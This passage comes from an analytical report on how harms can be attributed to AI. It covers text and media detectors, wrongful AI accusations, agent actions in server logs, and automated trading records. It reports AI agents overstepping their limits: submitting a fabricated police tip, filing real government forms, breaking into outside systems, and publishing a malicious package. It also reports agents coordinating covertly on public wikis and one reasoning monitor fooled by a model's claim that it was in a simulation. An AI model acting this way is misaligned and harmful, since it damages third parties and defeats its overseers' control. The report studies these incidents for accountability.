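The two studies tested Pangram on different tasks, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Every text in Nakajima and Mizuno's test had human ideas in AI prose. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on that category, where their models did worst. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts had a target of at most 250 words, while documents in the other study averaged 751. Pangram also changed from version 3.3.2 to 4.1 between the studies. Nobody has run the newer version on the same rewrites, so it's hard to say how much each difference matters.

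Both studies found few false positives, so a flag from a detector like Pangram is much more informative than the absence of one. If 1% of abstracts were rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the worst case, about 91% of Pangram's flags would be correct at the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured. If half of the abstracts were Muse-Glimmer's and Pangram passed one as human, the chance that Muse-Glimmer wrote it would only fall from 50% to 44%.

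People can also rewrite AI-generated text to hide its origin. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced the recall of an OpenAI detector from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. That detector is old, but the Muse-Glimmer result suggests that a change of model can unintentionally have the same effect.

### Which company's model was it?

Someone who has been harmed may want to know which developer to complain to. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other models to name the company behind each text. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, no model tested got more than 35% right.

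The mistakes followed a pattern. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. A victim who relied on such a detector could easily blame the wrong company. Identifying the exact model is even harder. Fable 5.2 identified it for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

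### AI text in newspapers and on the web

Detectors are more reliable for estimating how common AI text is than for judging a single text, because researchers can correct a total for known error rates. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

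False alarms can't explain much of this. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 170 articles in the whole collection, compared with the roughly 17,000 it flagged. Employees of Pangram's maker helped write this paper too, but Nakajima and Mizuno's independent test found an even lower false positive rate. The "mixed" label is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it could mean that AI drafted half the article or that it tidied up a few paragraphs.

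Newspapers rarely told readers about their use of AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Only 12 of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI and explained its use. Some reporters may not have known that AI was involved. One article in the Calexico Chronicle seemed mostly human-written but contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated, and someone had probably supplied that quotation to the reporter.

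On the wider web, AI text is more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of the pages web crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on more than 5 million pages and corrects for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked, which include many small-business and personal sites.

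These figures help set the base rate for an investigation. If someone traces a harm to an obscure web page, the chance that the page contains AI text is more than one in four before anyone examines it.

### Images, voices and video

How well people recognise AI images varies widely with the images researchers show them. In an online experiment reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged images from a pool of 120 real and AI-generated examples. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But Pavão chose the images to be hard, so the result is weak evidence of how well people recognise the AI images they usually see online.

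*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested people on real portraits and portraits from two leading image generators of July 2025. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that participants correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. It also found that the best AI models now do better than young adults at this task, though the models' confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right than people's confidence is.

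Other research suggests that people are less able to tell the difference. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on fake legal evidence, cites a large study across several countries in which participants often did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated images, audio and text. Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious images together. It also cites earlier research in which people and software made different mistakes, so combining their judgments could help.

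Like text detectors, image detectors do worse on new models, though so far the drop has been smaller. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested its own detector, FOX, and several rivals on 33 generators. FOX had a mean AUC of 0.961 across all of them and 0.934 on the 14 newest, which include the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3. One rival fell from 0.915 to 0.856. As with AI commits, if AI images are rare, most of the flags from a detector with an AUC this high can still be wrong. *AIGI-26* (2026), a newer set of test images, notes that a benchmark can only measure performance on the generators that existed when it was built.

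Voices may be the most worrying case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also reports that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people. Fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to recognise than text or audio alone, perhaps because they have more places where errors can appear.

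The report takes the voice result as a sign that impersonation is becoming a greater risk, which seems right. But it doesn't show how much fraud uses cloned voices, and neither would a count of victims' reports. A person who believes their son phoned from a police station to ask for money may later learn that the call was a fraud but still not know whether they heard a clone or a human impostor on a bad line. If nobody recorded the call, no detector can check it. Some victims won't realize that AI was used, and others will probably assume they heard a clone because they have read about voice cloning.

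### Wrongful accusations

False positives matter most when someone uses a detector against a particular person. The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* reports a Center for Democracy and Technology poll, which found that 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year. One university student in the article lost a scholarship after a detector flagged her paper. She said she had used only Grammarly, a writing tool that her university recommended.

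Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay on Christian and Islamic civilisations. His professor told him that the detector Turnitin showed a 100% probability of AI authorship, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, which draws on an interview in The Times. Newby said he had worked on the essay for hours, with help from the university's tutors for students with learning and neurological disorders. His family spent over $100,000 on the case. In early 2026 a judge reversed the punishment and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

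People sometimes accuse others of using AI without relying on a detector. The Independent's *Michigan student accused of AI-generating papers sues for disability discrimination* reports that a University of Michigan student alleges her instructors treated her formal, highly organised style as evidence of AI use. Her clinicians link that style to anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. She also alleges that the instructors gave an AI her own outlines and compared the output with her paper. If they did, the test was badly flawed, because two essays written from the same outline are likely to resemble each other whoever wrote them.

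*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that such errors are partly unavoidable because students write so differently from one another. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI that the total variation distance between their work and the AI's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. Across all students, that means at least 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays.

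The mathematics is correct, but Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that these figures are far too pessimistic for the best current detectors. With a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the same formula implies that only about one in 9,000 of the human writers in their datasets could be that close to AI. Those writers may well be unrepresentative of students, especially students working in a second language or following a strict template. Many schools also use other or older detectors. Garland's argument is therefore a good reason to measure false positives separately for each group of students, but it does not show that every detector must fail.

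Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of honest essays, a school system that checks a million of them will flag about 100. The students who wrote those 100 may struggle to convince their teachers, who will have heard, correctly, that the detector is almost never wrong.

Publishers have similar disputes. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that editors are turning to detectors, and that writers who say they are innocent are left wondering what triggered them. In May 2026 someone accused a writer of using AI in a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues suggest that Granta's method was only a few months ahead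 of its time. They may be right, but Granta could not have known how often Claude was wrong about stories like that one.

A correct flag doesn't prove that an author broke a rule either. Schnell separates several claims that people tend to merge: that a text resembles AI writing, that an AI produced it, that a particular person used the AI, and that doing so broke a rule. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 a computer science conference rejected 178 submissions to one track without review, 18.4% of the total, after screening them with a commercial detector. At Pangram's measured false positive rate, probably none of those papers would be purely human. That doesn't show that each author broke the rules, and drafts or a conversation with the author are better evidence on that than another detector.

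### An AI author doesn't make an AI-caused harm

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports that a dialysis clinic has closed, and some patients miss their treatment. A detector flags the article, and the reporter admits to using AI. As with the hospital's faulty line of code, this shows only that AI was involved, not that it caused the harm. The reporter might have made the same mistake without AI by trusting a false press release.

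Russell and colleagues have the most relevant figures. They checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human, and found invented or false claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the AI-labelled articles would otherwise have had the same error rate as the human-labelled ones, AI caused the errors in about 36 of the 41. That's a big assumption, because AI use is concentrated in small newspapers, which may have fewer editors and might have made more mistakes anyway. It would be more convincing to follow the same reporters and see whether their error rates rose as they took up AI.

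AI can also make a harm worse without making any single article worse. In the hour a person takes to write one false story about the clinic, an AI can write versions for a thousand websites. A person could have written any one of them. AI's contribution is the number of versions, which a detector that examines one article at a time will not show.

Even when a scammer uses a cloned voice, AI may not have caused the loss. Few criminals could imitate a stranger's son without AI, but people fell for callers who claimed to be a relative in trouble long before voice cloning existed. The clone made no difference if the victim would have believed any frightened young man on a bad line.

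## Can an AI agent's actions on a computer system be told apart from a person's?

An action on a computer carries much less evidence of who or what produced it than a story or a voice recording does. A command to delete a record is the same whether a person or an AI agent sends it, so investigators have to rely on what the system recorded about the sender. Most systems record which account sent the command, but not whether a human was using the account.

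### What ordinary logs record

When someone opens a web page, the server normally logs their network address, the time, the page they asked for and the name their browser reports. A company's internal server usually also logs the user's account and the command it ran. Engineers use these logs to find faults, and security staff use them to see which account did what.

Suppose a clerk at a hospital asks an AI agent to tidy the supplier list, and the agent deletes the firm that delivers dialysis fluid. The agent works in the clerk's browser, where the clerk is logged in. The hospital's log will show the clerk's account, the address of the clerk's computer, the time and the deletion. It would show the same if the clerk had deleted the firm by mistake. The server checks only whether the account has permission to delete suppliers, and the agent has the clerk's permissions.

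Speed and IP address may hint at whether a person or an agent acted. If a hospital clerk's account changes 40 records in a minute, the clerk probably didn't do it by hand, but they could have used a bulk-editing tool or an old script. An agent that runs in a data centre will connect from that data centre's IP address instead of the clerk's, but so will plenty of ordinary software. Some agents may have their own account or identifier, which makes them much easier to tell apart from a person. Otherwise the best evidence is the agent's own log, which the hospital may not have.

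### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders received a tip from someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had made it up. The dates come from the police and from Anthropic's account to them:

- July 18: Haiku submits the tip at 11:27 p.m., during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages. The tip goes to spam and never reaches investigators.
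- September 28: Anthropic discovers the submission and stops the test.
- October 7: Anthropic tells the police.
- October 9: The police and Anthropic both make the incident public.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, though they then found it in the website's records. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and another nine to report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

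The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. The blank name and contact fields or the vague wording may have counted against it. Either way, a spam label only means that a message doesn't seem worth reading. Human hoaxers and advertisers must send a lot of what such a form receives, and people can ignore a message without knowing whether AI wrote it.

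The tip referred to someone matching a description, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. A detective who noticed this would probably have suspected a crank. The tip was also only three sentences long, which gives a text detector very little to analyze.

Once Anthropic had the transcript of the model's instructions and actions, there was little doubt that AI had caused the false tip. Nobody at the company had asked for one. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The tip did little harm because it went to spam. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent a few hours on it and then filed it with other useless tips.

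### What else the transcripts contained

Anthropic described the tip alongside other cases in its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company had started reading transcripts in July, beginning with security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later added tests on live websites, its staff's use of Claude and some of its training environments, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

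Several cases would have been hard for the website's owner to recognise as an AI's work. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. In another, Haiku was told to stop before the final submission but went ahead several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them. They probably looked to the staff who received them like applications from people who had given up halfway.

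In another case, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. It used a token, a short code that the agency's public dashboard gives every visitor's browser for requesting information. The agency's log would presumably show a visitor with a valid token. Separately, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran its calculations there. An administrator who examined the server's log closely might well have seen a break-in, but would have had no obvious reason to attribute it to an AI system trying to finish a scientific analysis.

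Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but that is the company's own judgement and is hard to check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic left out the names of the outside organisations at the request of some of them, so reporters can't ask most of these organisations whether they had noticed anything.

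### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents that summer. On July 21, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents within a day. A fourth came to light in August.

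In each incident, a model was working on a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
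- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
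- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The last three incidents happened between April and July. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and had reached two of the three by July 30. Neither had detected anything. PyPI's automatic defences did remove the malicious package after about an hour, but they flagged it as malware and would presumably have treated a person's malware the same way. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms scanning new software, yet Anthropic still had to tell PyPI's team about the incident.

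A complete record of an agent's actions is of limited use if nobody reviews it. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The record was also harder to search than the quick result in July suggested. The first review used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the January incident was in that set. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found the incident while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. By then the break-in was about seven months old.

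Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Most came from its own testing and training, so the result is weak evidence about what customers' agents have done. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

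There are two reasons not to treat the search as a clean bill of health. It was only looking for serious cases: Anthropic published the result on September 9 and didn't discover the Philadelphia tip, which was already seven weeks old, until September 28. An AI reviewer can also believe a misleading transcript. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. (Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.)

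A transcript is also much better evidence of what an agent did than of why. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased, though it couldn't find a single root cause.

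### When outsiders notice first

Hugging Face detected a break-in to its own systems when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, it concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, taking many thousands of actions across numerous short-lived computing environments.

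Hugging Face correctly identified an AI agent from its logs, but said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It considered two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, and an open-weight model with no restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing. Hugging Face had not been able to tell from the logs that there was no human attacker.

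Investigators could learn far more from OpenAI's records. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's agents also used other people's websites to talk to each other. Between May and June 2026, they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming site that volunteers edit. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, when Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents were taking some kind of web research test.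 They had worked out that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to collaborate on the test.

The agents hadn't hidden who they were. They signed pages with names like "OpenAIResearcher", and the server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue is strong alone, because anyone can type that name and many companies rent computers from Azure. But combined with thousands of messages about a shared task, the two clues made a good case that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on this wiki.

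The evidence for other sites is weaker. By September 10, a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were only a handful of posts. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. Fortune (2026) describes the agents on the newly identified sites only as "seemingly built by OpenAI".

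The owners of these sites raised no alarm, which is unsurprising because some may not have looked at their sites for years. Reuters lists a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a two-decade-old hobbyist site about text-editing software. None of those owners answered Reuters' messages.

### How investigators infer AI use in attacks by people

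A criminal or government that uses AI to break into computers has no reason to admit it. Investigators usually look at how fast the attack was, how much it covered and what the attacker left behind. They may also get help from the company that provides the AI model.

Speed can suggest that an AI agent carried out an attack, but it isn't proof. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers who used Claude, describes one who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers collected over 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. That is about one set a minute, and an ordinary script could copy data at that rate. Speed is better evidence of AI when each step depends on understanding the result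 of the previous one, as it would in an unfamiliar network, though a skilled team that had prepared well might be just as quick.

Similarly, high volume is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that an attacker used AI, because attackers have automated their work for decades. For example, one criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, using ten rented computers and a conventional scanning tool. Hugging Face had a stronger basis for its conclusion because it could reconstruct how thousands of actions fitted together.

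Attackers can be careless about what they leave behind. The criminal who scanned the apps exposed the address of one of their own servers and several access codes. Files that attackers leave exposed can include scripts, or parts of an agent's instructions, that point to AI. However, Anthropic notes that anyone can now download ready-made software for running attacks with AI agents. An investigator who recognises this software can tell that an agent was probably involved, but not who ran it or which model it used.

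A complex attack on many victims once suggested to investigators that a government or a well-funded gang was behind it, but Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is responsible. Sophistication isn't a reliable sign of AI either, since skilled people carried out complex attacks long before today's AI models existed.

The AI provider's own records are by far the best evidence. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. A victim might have noticed a deceptive email or a copied mailbox, but Anthropic could see that AI had set up the infrastructure for the emails, run some of the commands inside victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It could also see that the attacks on different victims were connected.

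As in the hospital clerk example, even these records identify an account, not a person. In one case, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the provider had gone by the account alone, it would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

Anthropic's report covers only Claude, and the company chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use it to estimate what share of attacks involve AI. Anthropic also tries to judge, from the speed, scale and depth of attacks, how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a harm is AI-caused, but the report has no comparison group of similar attackers who worked without AI. According to the report, criminals were already stealing and reselling data in much the same way before.

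### Confirmed cases and suspected ones

AI involvement is fairly well confirmed when a developer says its own model did something and has transcripts to support the claim. The Philadelphia tip and the four break-ins meet that standard, and the Hugging Face attack has met it since OpenAI's disclosure. The public still mostly has to rely on the developers' accounts for the details. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, which should reduce that reliance.

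When Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025, it could see in its own records that the attackers had used AI to carry out autonomous attacks, but it had to infer who they were. It said then that it was highly confident they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, while its September 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". A provider can easily know which tools attackers used without knowing who they are, whereas the victim in an ordinary investigation may have a good idea of who would want to attack it and no idea which tools they used.

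Most of the smaller websites on the volunteers' list remain suspected cases. The same is true of a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website. The research organisation Transluce found evidence of the attack, but The Insider describes the agents only as presumably linked to OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with other government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. This makes it more plausible that its agents were also behind the attack, but doesn't confirm it.

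There is no good way to estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. That seems likely, since Anthropic's first search missed a break-in and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

### When no provider has a transcript

In most of the confirmed cases, the developer was running the model on its own systems or selling access to it, and could read what the model had done. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only they can keep a transcript, and they may not. Police could recover a saved transcript by seizing the computer, but they would first have to identify the user.

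The victim's logs would be just as useful as before. Hugging Face could have detected the break-in, repaired the damage and concluded that an AI agent was responsible, whatever model the agent used. But its July 16 statement might have been the final account of the incident. Nobody could have come forward five days later to say whose agents they were, and no outside investigators could have read the agents' reasoning and messages. Hugging Face would probably still be looking for a human attacker.

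Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

Anthropic was able to connect the espionage group's victims, who didn't know about each other, and to search for further cases by reviewing 481 million transcripts, though the review was imperfect. Nobody can do either for a model that thousands of people run privately, because no provider holds an equivalent collection of transcripts.

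The loss would be greatest for harms that the victim doesn't notice. Suppose a hobbyist had given an open-weight model the same loosely worded task that Anthropic gave Haiku, and the model had sent the same tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip would also have gone to spam, but no company would have found it in September, and the police would have had no reason to go back and look.

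## Can AI be identified behind trades and prices?

A hospital's log can't show whether a clerk or an AI agent using the clerk's account took an action. Financial markets have partly solved this problem, because regulators and exchanges make firms label each trade or order with the person or computer program behind it. Firms have supplied these labels for years, so the labels give some idea of what similar ones could do elsewhere. Shops and petrol stations don't have to disclose whether an algorithm set their prices, so anyone looking for one has to infer it from how the prices move.

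### Labels for automated trading

An investment firm in the EU has to report its trades to a regulator. One field in the report identifies the person or computer algorithm in the firm that decided to buy or sell. Another identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange. The European Commission (2017) requires these identifiers because whoever makes these decisions may be responsible for market abuse.

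Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and leaves a program to pick the exchange. The firm names the manager in the first field and the program in the second. If several people or programs shared a decision, the firm names only the one with primary responsibility, and firms judge this differently. Financial Institutions News' *Market Watch considers transaction reporting issues* (2023) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found that some firms named senior managers, and questioned whether firms should name people who only oversee such decisions. A firm that always names a manager will seem to use no algorithms to make decisions, even if it uses many.

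The fields also cover only decisions made within the firm, whether by a person or an algorithm. If a client dictates how to execute a trade, the firm should enter the default code "NORE", according to the guidelines in *Block 5* (2016) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. A client's AI agent could therefore choose the exchange, and the report would not show that an algorithm was involved.

American futures exchanges label orders instead of completed trades. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) CME Group, which runs the big Chicago exchanges, has required orders to be marked as manual or automated since June 2011. According to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), an order is manual only if a person enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and all of it goes to the exchange at once. If a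 person types in an order and software then manages how it reaches the market, the order counts as automated. Each order also carries an operator ID, and firms must keep the full record for at least five years, with times accurate to the millisecond.

Firms sometimes get the labels wrong. CME fined Interactive Brokers $10,000 in early 2023 for inaccurate markers, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023). The fine also covered operator IDs shared by several people and the firm's failure to show that it could monitor an automated system at all times. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021) records a $2,000 fine against DV Trading for not identifying the people who had entered manual messages. Both fines are small for trading firms. These cases show that errors happen but not how often, because calculating an error rate would require a sample of orders whose true origin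 someone had checked.

British penalties for bad reporting can be much larger. In 2025 the FCA fined Sigma Broking £1,087,300 for five years of failures in its transaction reports (FCA, 2025). The fine covered the reports in general, so it doesn't show how often the fields about people and algorithms were wrong either.

Even a perfectly accurate marker of automated orders would not narrow an investigation much, because a suspicious order was already likely to have come from an automated system. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) split CME's trading volume between November 2016 and October 2018 into automated and manual. The automated share was 84% for currencies, 68% for metals and 56% for agricultural products. Combining the paper's figures for all product groups gives an automated share of about 70% for the whole market.

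### No label for AI

Neither the CME marker nor the EU fields distinguish an AI model from any other program. The CME marker has two values, manual and automated, so a ten-line script that sells whenever a price falls by 2% gets the same value as a language model that reads the news and decides what to sell.

The EU approach is more useful here because each algorithm has its own identifier. A regulator who sees the same identifier on a series of odd trades can ask the firm which program it belongs to. ICE Futures U.S.'s *IFUS Trader Identification FAQ* describes a similar requirement at another American exchange for each automated trading system to have a unique ID. In both cases the firm still has to say what the program is, just as the AI developer had to supply the transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

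AI can also be involved in an order that a firm correctly labels as manual. A trader who asks a chatbot what to buy and then types in the order has placed a manual order. If an AI agent places an order by clicking through a trading screen in someone's name, the order should count as automated under CME's definition. But it would come through software made for people, and might well be marked manual if nobody changed the setting.

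In a May 2026 case, ICE Futures U.S. (2026) found that one of DV Trading's automated systems had placed several improper orders in crude oil futures on October 29, 2024, because it was working from out-of-date prices. The firm noticed, moved the system to a test environment and redeployed it several times, but the orders continued throughout the session. A unique ID can identify the system responsible, but an investigator would have to examine the system itself to find out that its prices were out of date.

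### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known attempt to reconstruct an automated market event followed the crash of May 6, 2010, a year before CME required its marker. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices returned to sensible levels within about half an hour.

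Regulators had detailed data. The exchange's records for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, gave the time, price, quantity, and buyer's and seller's accounts for every trade. For shares, Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) analysed over 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings after 12 days and their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), after 147 days.

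*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. Investors were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that these traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterward. Some individual shares kept falling, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below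 their 2:40 levels.

The official report did not name the mutual fund company or settle on one cause. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed it up as "no one culprit" in the statement *Crash Cart*.

The records identified accounts but not what kind of trader was behind each one. Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer this from behaviour. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they looked for those that met three conditions in the three days before the crash:

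- The account traded at least 10 contracts on one or more days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the amount it had traded.
- Its position during the day stayed close to that final position, with a typical deviation of at most 0.5% of the amount traded.

Kirilenko and colleagues classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders. On the day of the crash, those accounts made up 29% of trading volume. Their buying and selling followed price changes as it had on the previous three days, and together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. This suggests that their programs were trading as usual, rather than malfunctioning, when a sale far too large for them to absorb arrived. The accounts' burst of selling coincided with further price falls, but Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from their statistics because prices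 and positions affect each other.

The official report drew partly on an early version of the paper, so the paper does not independently confirm it. Others disagreed about the mutual fund's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program had only placed orders that waited for a buyer, and so had never directly pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of the program's orders were instead meant to be filled at once at whatever price was available. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between E-mini prices and share prices may have broken down that afternoon. So researchers with unusually detailed records still disputed how a known program, following a known rule, had affected the market.

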